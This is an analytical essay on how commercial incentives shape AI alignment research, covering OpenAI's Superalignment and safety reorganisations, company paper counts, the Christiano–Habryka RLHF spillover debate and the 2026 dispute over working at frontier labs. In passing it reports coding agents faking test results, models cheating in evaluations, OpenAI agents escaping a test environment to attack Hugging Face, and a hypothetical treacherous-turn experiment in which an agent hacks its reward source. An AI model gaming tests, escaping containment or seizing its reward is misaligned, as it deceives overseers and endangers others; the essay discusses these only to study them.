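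The promise of capability could pull safety researchers toward product work even if everyone acts in good faith. Suppose a company funds safety research because it improves the product, and two teams want the same chips. One expects that by the next release it can halve how often a coding agent fakes its test results. The other wants to learn how people could supervise a system that is better than they are at every part of its job. The second project may take five years, will probably fail, and addresses a problem that no customer has yet. A manager who believes that safety research improves the product will choose the first project nearly every time.

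Researchers then propose projects that managers are likely to approve, and students learn the methods that companies hire for. After a few years, most people who call themselves alignment researchers may be working on current products. Mathematical theory loses out because it may never lead to anything a company can sell. Worst-case testing fares even worse because its most valuable result is a reason to delay a launch. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that companies do carry out safety research in general, but that it struggles internally against projects that more obviously make money.

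Subsidies could make this worse. One reader of AE Studio's 2025 proposal worried that companies would relabel capability work as alignment to collect them, but a company might not need to. Suppose it already plans to spend $50 million teaching its model to follow instructions, which it can truthfully call alignment. A 20% credit would give it $10 million for research it would have done anyway. Test scores won't reliably reveal this, because many safety tests mostly measure general capability. The government could pay only for research with no obvious commercial use, but AE Studio asked for "capability-friendly" research.

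### Product development in disguise

In her 2023 essay *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, Berkeley PhD student Jessica Dai argued that commercial incentives had already changed the field. The essay describes the "financial sidequest" of companies that want to make AI safe but also have to sell it. Dai thought this often turned alignment into "product development in disguise", and jokingly compared RLHF to focus groups.

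OpenAI and Anthropic were training their models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Dai considered these reasonable aims for a chatbot, but pointed out that choosing values for a useful product is easier than choosing values that would prevent a catastrophe. Averaging people's judgments is also easier than dealing with serious disagreement between them. The training might also change only how a model sounds. For example, one of the principles Anthropic used to train Claude was to choose the answer that *implied* that the AI wanted only good things for humanity.

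Dai found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main alignment methods were so well suited to building products. RLHF, at least, has a less suspicious explanation. Christiano and colleagues developed it in 2017 both for safety and to make machine learning more widely useful, and it became a main method partly because it worked in products. Alignment ideas with no commercial use were never likely to become as prominent, even if just as many people kept working on them. Dai did not want the companies to stop this research. Dai accepted that they might both build good products and prevent disasters, but thought their incentives made this unlikely.

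### The Superalignment team

OpenAI seemed to offer a counterexample in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI justified the project by citing the danger that such systems might kill or enslave people, not any benefit to its products.

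OpenAI dissolved the team ten months later. Half a dozen people told Kahn (2024), for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. The team did publish research on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

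One source said that nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of the total in the last year. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team had received about 1 to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That would be less than half of 5% a year. It could fit the third interpretation, but OpenAI closed the team long before the fourth year.

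Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Palazzolo reports in *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name* that Leike also complained that his team had too little say over OpenAI's work. The company reassigned the team's roughly 25 remaining members, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that their work would become part of broader research efforts. A former researcher told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left by that August. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

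Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, had replied to Leike by calling for rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean much more emphasis on testing models in development, and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. Skeptics worry about this shift, but there is also a scientific case for it, because an experiment on a real model can show that a theory is wrong.

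Products were probably not the only cause. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman was reinstated. Kahn's sources said that without him, no one on the team had enough influence to get it computing power. Most of them thought the shortage got worse after the failed removal, but one said it had been a problem from the start.

The episode shows that research without a quick commercial return can lose out even after a public promise. It doesn't show that the commercial argument for alignment was responsible, because OpenAI hadn't used that argument to justify the team. AE Studio could even cite the episode as support, since a commitment based on danger alone lasted less than a year. Superalignment might have kept its chips if it had improved the company's products, but that would probably have required it to work on different problems.

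### Safety inside model development

In early 2026, OpenAI also disbanded its Mission Alignment team and moved the seven members to other teams, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's main job was to explain OpenAI's mission to the public and to its own employees, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Ftrain. It also helped check that the company's operations were consistent with that mission, says Data Phoenix. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about technical research, even though its name sounds like a successor to Superalignment.

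A more important change came that July, when Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts the reorganization as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader.

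Mark Chen said OpenAI's reorganization would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches, as Engadget's Jackson Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. According to a statement quoted by Gizmodo, OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate.

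This is a plausible reason. A separate team that first tests a model shortly before launch can object to it but can't easily fix it, whereas someone who helps train it can change the data or the reward. Glaese had also been OpenAI's head of alignment, so the company did not simply put a product manager in charge of safety. If safety and capability improve together, it makes sense for the same people to work on both.

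The arrangement gives a leader responsible for both research progress and safety a reason to discount warnings that would slow the research. It also leaves people who have to make each new model safe enough to release, on an ever shorter schedule, with less time for problems that are years away. The company's stated reason for the arrangement addresses how much influence safety staff have on the next model, but not who will work on later ones.

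In August, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. The report came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody seems to have lost a job. They disagree about whether this still amounts to a team.

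These changes happened while OpenAI was preparing to go public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists several recent departures from OpenAI's safety and ethics staff, and cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of alignment work was messy. The timing suggests the changes may be connected to the IPO, but OpenAI was also replacing commercial executives.

### What do companies publish?

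One company's reorganisations don't show what the whole field is working on. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also judged whether each kind of research would make the companies' products more useful.

| Research area | Papers | Likely to make products more useful? |
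|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Yes, especially RLHF |
| Interpretability (understanding a model's internal workings) | 19 | Indirectly |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | Yes, by allowing higher-stakes uses |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Possibly |
| Honesty | 3 | Yes |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Some methods could make them less useful |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 | Unlikely in the near future |
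| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | No, except by making wider use safe |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 | Not much |

The three areas marked "yes" account for 44 papers, or 55% of the total, while the last four rows account for eight, or 10%. Delaney and colleagues found no papers mainly about control (limiting the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned) or the risks of AI systems interacting with each other. They expected companies to prefer forms of human feedback that work now over more speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges.

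This looks like a commercial pull, but the number of papers in each area only loosely matches its commercial value. Honest models would be very useful to customers, yet only three papers were about honesty. Interpretability had 19, although its commercial benefits are indirect. Anthropic wrote most of those, and Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the company's values and history more than its incentives. Control was a very new field, so the lack of papers doesn't necessarily mean that companies had avoided it.

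The counts are rough. The first version of the study left out relevant papers because of a mistake in the code. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's (2024) *IAPS*, a LessWrong post about the corrected version, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said that the study still missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability work and that its human-feedback category was much too broad. Adding the five missing papers he listed would raise interpretability from 24% to 28% of the total and lower human feedback from 39% to 36%.

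*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger count, differs on what companies neglect. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI by five companies and six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. About 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while research on bias had moved mostly to universities.

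Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for particular risks. After adjusting for shared authorship, they counted 24 company papers and 28 university papers on accuracy, which included made-up facts and coding errors. Universities published more than twice as many papers overall, so companies wrote about accuracy at about twice the academic rate. Companies had eight papers on misinformation and universities had 53, which puts the company rate at about a third of the academic one. This is roughly the pattern a commercial pull would produce, since customers notice coding errors, while misinformation often harms someone else. But the numbers are small, and a keyword search misses papers that use other words.

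Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on both commercial motives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which they think draws attention away from harms that AI products already cause. Many skeptics of the commercial argument fear instead that product work will crowd out research on existential risk. Work on making models more reliable for customers could displace research on both existential risk and present harms, but the two groups of critics would disagree about moving researchers from one to the other.

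It is also hard to judge from published papers how much effort companies put into research, or how good the work is. Companies keep some research secret for commercial or security reasons, so they may publish less without doing less research. Omitting a single paper can also change citation totals a lot. Strauss and colleagues used data with no citation count for the InstructGPT paper, which had about 13,000 citations. Including those would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters.

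### How could we tell diversion from growth?

Product work may also support long-term research. Sales pay for chips and salaries, and companies own most of the leading models that safety researchers want to study. According to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 90% of notable models came from industry by 2024. Researchers who have trained a commercial model also learn which ideas work in a real system. Critics who urge safety researchers to leave these companies have to weigh the loss of that access and experience.

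Long-term research can grow even while its share of the field falls. Suppose 40 of a field's 100 researchers work on the problems of future systems, and commercial interest then brings the total to 300. If 60 now work on those problems, their share has fallen from 40% to 20%, but there are 20 more of them. If only 25 do, at least 15 of the original 40 have stopped working on them. The share falls in both cases, but only the second is clearly diversion. The first could also involve diversion if 80 people would have worked on those problems without the commercial money.

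Some of the work that OpenAI dropped continued elsewhere. Leike moved to Anthropic and built a team to work on many of the same problems, including how to supervise systems more capable than people, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (Miao, 2026), a Chinese overview of company safety teams. Google DeepMind has one team for the severe risks of more advanced AI and another for the safety of its current Gemini models. The field therefore lost less than OpenAI did. Anthropic has also studied models that learned to cheat in training and then misbehaved in worse ways, which is close to the research on deliberately misaligned models that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect.

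AE Studio responds that it wants money to go to the research that companies neglect. It says that under 10% of people in the field expect current techniques to be enough by the time human-level AI arrives, and it offers researchers funding with "none of the incentives of the race to superintelligence". This makes it different from a company that funds only the research its next product needs.

But the promise of capability can also narrow a search for neglected ideas. Delaney and colleagues named three areas that might progress slowly without outside money: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start. They thought only work on interactions would clearly make products more useful. New designs might even produce less capable systems at first. A funder who insisted on capability gains would probably reject the other two areas, though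 they are among those that most need outside money. AE Studio doesn't always insist on such gains. It developed self-other overlap even though the method made the larger models slightly less capable.

Better evidence would come from tracking people and computing power over several years. The field has grown if the researchers now making products safer used to be ordinary engineers, but if they used to work on theory or future systems, commercial work has probably drawn them away. Better evidence would also show whether long-term teams keep their chips in the weeks before a launch, and how often a worrying test result delays one. Outsiders rarely see this information. The public learned how little computing power Superalignment had received only because people who knew its work talked to reporters.

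## Does alignment research speed up dangerous AI?

If alignment research makes AI more capable, it also brings dangerous AI closer. Advocates present the extra capability as a benefit, but anyone who thinks AI is already advancing faster than people can make it safe has to count it as a drawback. These unintended gains are called capability spillover. They can be commercial as well as technical, because a method that makes AI easier to sell attracts money for more chips and researchers.

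Some speedup in AI capabilities is worth accepting if alignment research brings safety forward by more than it brings dangerous AI forward. Suppose AI will become dangerously capable 60 months from now, and people will learn how to make such a system adequately safe 72 months from now. For the 12 months in between, somebody could build a dangerous system that nobody knows how to make safe.

| | Dangerous capability | Adequate safety | Gap |
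|---|---|---|---|
| No extra research | Month 60 | Month 72 | 12 months |
| Project A | Month 57 | Month 66 | 9 months |
| Project B | Month 52 | Month 66 | 14 months |

Both projects bring adequate safety forward by six months. Project A brings capability forward by three months, so it narrows the gap. Project B brings capability forward by eight months, so it widens the gap, although its researchers could truthfully say they had made adequate safety arrive sooner.

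The time governments have to prepare matters as well as the gap. Project A gives them three fewer months to pass laws or work out how to verify a treaty, and alignment research does little to speed up that work. The two dates also depend on each other, because AI may do much of the safety research. If 12 months of work remain when AI becomes dangerous, and AI then triples the pace of that work, the gap is only 4 months. Project B's 14-month gap would shrink to less than 5. People who expect this much help from AI will worry less about spillover, provided they trust the AI doing the work.

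People can also close the gap by delaying dangerous capability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes "safety progress", the ability to develop new levels of capability safely, from "capability restraint", the ability to hold development back when safety requires it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come to think that progress on safety alone is not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he called for slower improvement in AI models so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

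### The 2023 argument over RLHF

About two months after ChatGPT came out, Paul Christiano published a defence of the RLHF research he had done at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments, and they tried to work out how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT.

Christiano first argued that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capability should be a small part of the total, unless the details of a particular case suggest otherwise. They are a small fraction of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra researcher adds less than the one before. Christiano pointed out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from ordinary language researchers at Google. Alec Radford of OpenAI then introduced the idea of training it to predict large amounts of text, which also had nothing to do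 with alignment.

Christiano thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to become more important as models improved, but by then other people would be increasingly certain to use it anyway. His wild guess was that his own work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

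In return, alignment researchers gained practical experience they would need for more ambitious methods. Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would at best create an overhang, where unused abilities would build up in base models until somebody applied RLHF and unlocked those abilities all at once. One reader replied that it would be better if people then agreed not to rush ahead.

Habryka thought ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capability as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, mainly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed at least half of this effect to RLHF. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. Others had answered that, if so, commercially minded researchers would already have been working on it. After ChatGPT, Habryka considered that answer refuted. He also said RLHF's defenders could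 not now claim that somebody else would have done the work, because they had justified the research partly by saying it might not happen without them.

Another reader suggested that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had made no difference. Christiano rejected this argument, although it would have cleared him of speeding up AI. "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters," he wrote, and most effects in science are of this kind. He and Habryka therefore agreed that they needed to estimate how much sooner AI progress had come because of the research.

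### From dollars to weeks

Christiano at first called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable, partly because he thought it referred to OpenAI. Habryka meant the whole industry, including large technology companies' internal spending. He guessed that the total for 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion, and that it could vary by about half from year to year. If half of that variation depended on how well particular products did, products could account for $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT would need to account for 8 to 20% of this to reach $10 billion, which seemed plausible for the most successful AI product to date.

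Christiano was probably happy to accept the claim once he understood that it was about an increase of 2 to 5% in a very broad total. Another commenter thought the total was inflated. If a company spent $50 billion in a year, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary and an average salary of $300,000, it would need about 55,000 people working on AI. The largest technology companies had only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each.

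Christiano and Habryka still disagreed about how much sooner the money would bring advanced AI. If AI progress were proportional to investment, a year with 2 to 5% more money would bring it forward by one to two and a half weeks. Christiano estimated under one week for a single year, and one to four weeks for the whole ChatGPT release. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks for the release, because he expected much of the new money to go directly towards human-level AI, where he thought each dollar might have three to five times the usual effect. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race far more intense.

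| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| What RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's impact | Little more than supervised training on good dialogues would have | At least half |
| Extra AI investment because of ChatGPT | About $10 billion is acceptable, if counted very broadly | About $10 billion, later raised by half |
| How much sooner advanced AI arrives because of the release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
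| Would others have used RLHF? | Almost certainly, unless cruder methods worked as well | Doubtful; no lab without ties to OpenAI's team had done it |

If RLHF accounts for half of Habryka's eight to sixteen weeks, it brought dangerous AI forward by four to eight weeks. By the timing test, RLHF research was then worthwhile only if it brought adequate safety forward by more than that. On Christiano's estimate of his own work, a few days of safety progress would be enough. Neither of them estimated how many weeks of safety progress RLHF produced, so even an exact figure for the speedup would not tell us whether the research widened or narrowed the gap between dangerous AI and adequate safety.

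### What happened afterwards

Events since 2023 have tested some of these disagreements, though none of them cleanly.

Habryka thought the bad behavior of Microsoft's Bing chatbot supported his view that RLHF mattered commercially. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone, its failures would still be far worse than ChatGPT's. Others blamed careless training, because Bing repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. Later research with small sets of carefully chosen examples supports Christiano about the quality of a typical answer, but it provides less evidence about the rare, appalling answers Habryka had in mind.

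Christiano was right that reinforcement learning would become more important. It became central to reasoning models, and DeepSeek's version rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems, which doesn't require human preference data. This suggests that commercial developers would have had their own reasons to try reinforcement learning on language models. But RLHF had already shown that it was practical, so their work is imperfect evidence of what would have happened without RLHF.

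Habryka's figure of $10 billion for investment looks small in hindsight. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and the next month Microsoft and Google presented chatbots within two days of each other. Capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent company and Meta rose from roughly $150 billion in 2023 to well over $200 billion in 2024, mostly because of AI. ChatGPT would only need to have caused a small part of that increase to account for $10 billion.

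It is harder to know whether the boom would have come anyway. Christiano thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had badly underestimated what language models could do. He thought they would have found out soon, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so if he was right, ChatGPT started the boom about three and a half months early. However, OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF too, so this argument applies better to the decision to release ChatGPT than to the research behind it.

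Habryka also worried that ChatGPT would bring in more companies, including less careful ones, and make regulation harder. The field did become more crowded. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, for example, and its Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's test runs. Musk might well have started an AI company even without ChatGPT. Habryka may have been too pessimistic about regulation. The writer Scott Alexander, who strongly supports a global pause, thinks ChatGPT made one more likely by alerting the public. In *Against SURA* (2026), he recalls that before 2023 most people in AI safety considered a pause very unlikely.

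Christiano had made a similar point about timing. He argued that few people were doing anything about AI risk in 2018, so losing a week of that period mattered little, and an earlier public awakening might even help. Suppose ChatGPT appears in month 20 and dangerous AI in month 100, and most serious safety work happens in the 80 months between. If RLHF moves both events forward by one month, there are still 80 months for that work. But if ChatGPT also starts a race that brings dangerous AI forward to month 90, only 71 months are left. Christiano's argument applies to the first case, while Habryka was mostly worried about the second.

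The benefits of RLHF for alignment arrived later than Christiano had hoped. He had expected more ambitious methods, such as debate between AI systems, to start giving interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but they needed models about a hundred times larger. Christiano considered this delay the best argument against the value of his early work, since researchers could have waited for larger models and spent the time on methods that worked on small ones.

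Paul Christiano is now much more worried about how little time is left. In November 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, without a slowdown, there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government would arrive within a year. He expects better grading and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but he doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If he is right, RLHF and its successors have made current models easier to manage, but nobody yet knows how much sooner adequate safety will arrive because of them.

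### Can researchers avoid the side effects?

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a stricter standard in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They asked safety researchers to minimize side effects on general capability and to look for methods that improve safety relative to capability instead of raising both together. Companies already have strong reasons to improve capability, so safety researchers can add more by working on what companies would neglect.

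If this means avoiding all side effects, it rules out Project A, even though Project A narrows the gap by three months. If it means that safety has to gain more than capability, it permits Project A and rules out Project B, as the timing test does. The first, stricter reading is easier to apply, because researchers can check whether a new method raises scores on general tests, but nobody can measure a month of safety progress. It also relies less on researchers' own judgment of how much a project helps safety, which they will tend to overestimate if they enjoy the project or need funding for it.

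AE Studio looks for techniques that raise safety and capability together, which is roughly what Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers to avoid. Their advice makes most sense if researchers can get safety methods adopted without a capability gain, perhaps through regulation. AE Studio assumes that developers won't adopt such methods.

A discovery can also cause spillover, even if the researcher who makes it builds nothing useful. For example, a discovery by interpretability researchers helped others design an alternative to the transformer.

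Transformers use attention, which lets the model compare each word of a text with every earlier word. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so a text 32 times as long needs about 1,000 times as many. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic researchers described parts of the transformer that they called induction heads. These find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway" once, the model can predict "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs".

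Researchers looking for a replacement for attention that needs less computation turned this into a test for small models with new designs. They found that existing alternatives struggled, and changed the designs until the models passed. *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli and colleagues, 2023) used tests of this kind to develop a design called Hyena. In language models with under a billion parameters, Hyena matched the transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, its core operation ran 100 times faster than attention.

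The effect on timelines was probably small, because many people were already trying to replace attention and might have invented similar puzzles themselves, and the leading chatbots kept using attention. Still, Anthropic's researchers had published a finding about how existing models work, not a method for building better ones. A team can keep a finding like this private, but then other safety researchers can't use it either.

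Experiments designed to produce misbehaviour can have a similar side effect. One reader of Christiano's post imagined researchers trying to create a "treacherous turn", in which an AI agent behaves well until it can seize control of its own reward. Their first agent learns to hack the source of its reward, but stops once they penalise it for getting close. They then add a reward for exploring, since a powerful future system would presumably explore. This time the agent avoids the source for a long while, then suddenly hacks it. The researchers have learned something about the danger, but they have also shown that an exploration reward makes agents more effective. The reader acknowledged that exploration rewards were already well known, but worried about the general pattern.

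Christiano answered that researchers can run such experiments without finding new abilities, by putting a weak system in a situation where it has the same motive to turn on people that a powerful system might have. A weak overseer is enough, because the agent only has to be able to outwit that overseer. This would keep the spillover low, although the reader doubted that lessons from weak agents would carry over to systems that had acquired their abilities differently.

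### The dispute of autumn 2026

Between 2023 and late 2026, the debate widened from one technique to whether anyone worried about extinction should do alignment work at AI companies.

Much of this work is prosaic alignment, a term from a 2016 blog post by Christiano. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) revisits the post's argument. Christiano wrote that people might build human-level AI without any fundamentally new ideas about intelligence, and that nobody would know how to align it. He concluded that researchers should study this case without waiting to see what powerful AI looked like. Over the next decade, this became more or less the standard approach.

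On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged and the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown. On 8 October, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to resign too, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

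The software engineer Yair Halberstadt opposes this advice, but his *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) clearly summarizes the case against prosaic alignment. By his account, critics think current techniques are unlikely to work on superintelligence. But a company has to align a model to some extent before it can release it, so better techniques let companies release models sooner without making superintelligence any safer. They also make a "warning shot" less likely, meaning a non-catastrophic failure serious enough to frighten people into a pause.

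In the timing example, these critics would say that prosaic alignment makes dangerous capability arrive sooner, while adequate safety still arrives at month 72. Supporters of prosaic alignment answer that researchers are learning things that may help to align superintelligence. At the very least, they hope to make the next one or two generations of models safe enough to use for alignment research, which would make adequate safety arrive before month 72.

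Both sides accept that alignment work helps companies sell AI. AE Studio tells lawmakers this to persuade them to fund the work, while critics cite it to persuade people to stop doing it. Halberstadt also assumes it, complaining that less concerned researchers would concentrate on getting the current model "out the door". More evidence that alignment improves products would therefore not settle the dispute. The two sides disagree about what companies would do with a model they couldn't align, whether a pause is likely, and who would fill the jobs of researchers who quit.

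### Would companies wait?

The critics' argument works only if companies would hold back a model they could not align. Halberstadt thinks that assumption is naive. In *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), he predicts that, because too much money depends on releasing the model, companies would find "cheap tricks" that seem to work and then fail disastrously in unfamiliar situations. He strongly favours a slowdown or pause, but believes that companies can't slow down much without regulation.

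There is evidence for both sides. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update even though some expert testers had felt that something was off, which is how Halberstadt expects companies to behave. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 to the general public with filters in front of it. Filters don't change what a model is trying to do, so they are not alignment in the narrow sense. But Anthropic would probably have held the model back for longer without them, so this safety work probably did bring the release forward, as the critics say. It also seems that a company without good alignment techniques would try filters before giving up a launch.

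A commenter, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked Halberstadt what would follow if prosaic alignment already consisted of simple tricks. Halberstadt replied that the argument would fail if all equally capable models were equally well aligned, but that they plainly weren't. Halberstadt added that even an improvement from 90% to 99% safe would be worth having. Gray Swan's tests show large differences in how often commercial models cheat, but they can't show whether the techniques that work better now would still do so on a system much smarter than its testers.

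The warning-shot argument has a similar weakness. A failure helps only if people notice it, understand it and act on it. By autumn 2026, several public failures, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, had not led to a pause. Critics could answer that these failures contributed to the alarm that autumn and that worse ones would have had more effect. But deliberately leaving a fault unfixed so that it can serve as a warning puts other people's safety at risk, and a warning shot from a more powerful system might not leave time to react.

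### If no pause comes

Scott Alexander mainly argues that people should prepare for a world without a pause. *Against SURA* divides strategies for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is the fallback if nobody can arrange one. Under Plan C, the leading companies that take alignment seriously agree to pause among themselves for as long as their lead allows. They spend that time on alignment research with the help of nearly superintelligent AI systems, and release an aligned superintelligence just before their rivals catch up.

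Alexander thinks Plan A offers much better odds of survival and that everyone should work for it. But Plan C depends on the careful companies being ahead and having the best possible alignment teams. He objects to a position he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), which says that careful companies should stop and their safety-minded employees should quit, even if the race goes on without them. He thinks this gives up much of Plan C for at most a tiny improvement in Plan A's chances.

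The timing example shows how demanding Plan C is. If the careful companies are six months ahead and adequate safety is nine months away at the current pace, they succeed only if advanced AI speeds up alignment research by at least half and the systems doing the research can be trusted.

Halberstadt is optimistic about that speed-up. He notes that researchers have worked on the theory of alignment for years without getting close to a solution, but that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which people had also failed to prove for a very long time. That AI had only prosaic alignment, and it caused little harm. He thinks that if humanity survives without a pause, it will almost certainly be because somebody asked a descendant of today's models to solve alignment and it did a decent job. He wants prosaic alignment to keep the world safe until then and to make the model's answer reasonable to trust,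 although people should still check it.

The difficult part is checking that a proposed alignment method will work on a superintelligence. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, but nobody has a similar way to check an alignment method. Halberstadt partly anticipates this problem by asking theorists to break alignment down into concrete mathematical questions. If theorists can't do this, people will have to judge a proposal they may not fully understand, written by a system whose alignment is uncertain.

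Others object to Plan C on moral grounds. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice it is the same as openly trying to dominate AI, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys race to build something dangerous before the bad guys do. Buterin prefers what Alexander once called asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. Racing is not asymmetric in this way, because any company can decide that it is the responsible one.

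Most capability spillover helps careful and careless companies alike. RLHF, for example, helped both, so it did little to protect anyone's lead. A company could keep a useful alignment technique secret to stay ahead, but then its rivals' models would be less safe than they could have been. Plan C therefore gives companies a reason to hide the techniques that AE Studio hopes the whole industry will adopt.

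Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that nobody can be sure a pause will happen, and that the fallback, Plan C, accounts for a large share of the ways things could go well. But Mowshowitz thinks people need a very good reason to go on building something that might kill everyone. He thinks most actions that help one plan help the other, and that reasonable efforts to get people to stop would probably improve Plan C's chances too, though he is unsure about this. He thinks he and Alexander differ less in practice than it first appears.

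Herd and cousin_it (2026) reached partial agreement in a longer discussion, *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were satisfied, and each persuaded the other on many points. Commenting on Halberstadt's post the next day, Seth Herd said he had not seen anyone weigh the benefits and drawbacks at length and conclude that independent alignment research should stop. He thought people could work on alignment and a slowdown at the same time, since the two would help in different possible futures.

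### Who would take the jobs?

People who agree about the value of alignment research can still disagree about whether to do it inside a leading AI company. Halberstadt argues that declining such a job achieves nothing, because plenty of talented engineers want to work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind and someone equally good will take the job. Halberstadt also argues that this person won't care about existential risk, and so will help to release the current model and ignore research that might work on more advanced systems.

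A commenter called RationalElf drew the opposite conclusion from this argument. RationalElf argued that if somebody just as good would do the same job, people who worry about extinction can work where they are harder to replace, such as at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. RationalElf also doubted the premise, having seen companies leave alignment jobs empty or fill them with noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt answered that the replacement would be equally talented but would work on different things, and that his advice was for people whose alternative was a job outside AI safety, which in his case was ordinary software engineering.

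With that clarification, they mostly agree. Suppose a worried researcher at a company would spend 30% of their time on problems of future systems, and a less worried replacement would spend 5%. If the worried researcher takes an ordinary software job instead, the world loses a quarter of one person's research on those problems, and no release is delayed. If they work on those problems full-time at an independent organisation, the world gains three-quarters of a person's research, because their replacement at the company still contributes 5%. If RationalElf is right that the company struggles to replace people, leaving would also slow the company down a little, which would change the result.

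The replacement argument also seems to justify working in capability research, because somebody else would take those jobs too. Halberstadt raises this problem in a footnote and admits he has no clear-cut answer. He considers frontier capability research obviously bad and prosaic alignment a borderline case, so he thinks these arguments are enough to justify only the alignment work. This position is reasonable, but it depends on a prior judgment about how much good prosaic alignment does, which is the point in dispute.

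Employees can also have influence by leaving. Halberstadt thinks resigning, especially with colleagues, has more effect than never taking the job, and he recommends that people state their red lines publicly before they start. Coxon's resignation supports his view, since few people would have noticed if Coxon had never applied to Anthropic. It equally supports those who tell current employees to resign and say why.

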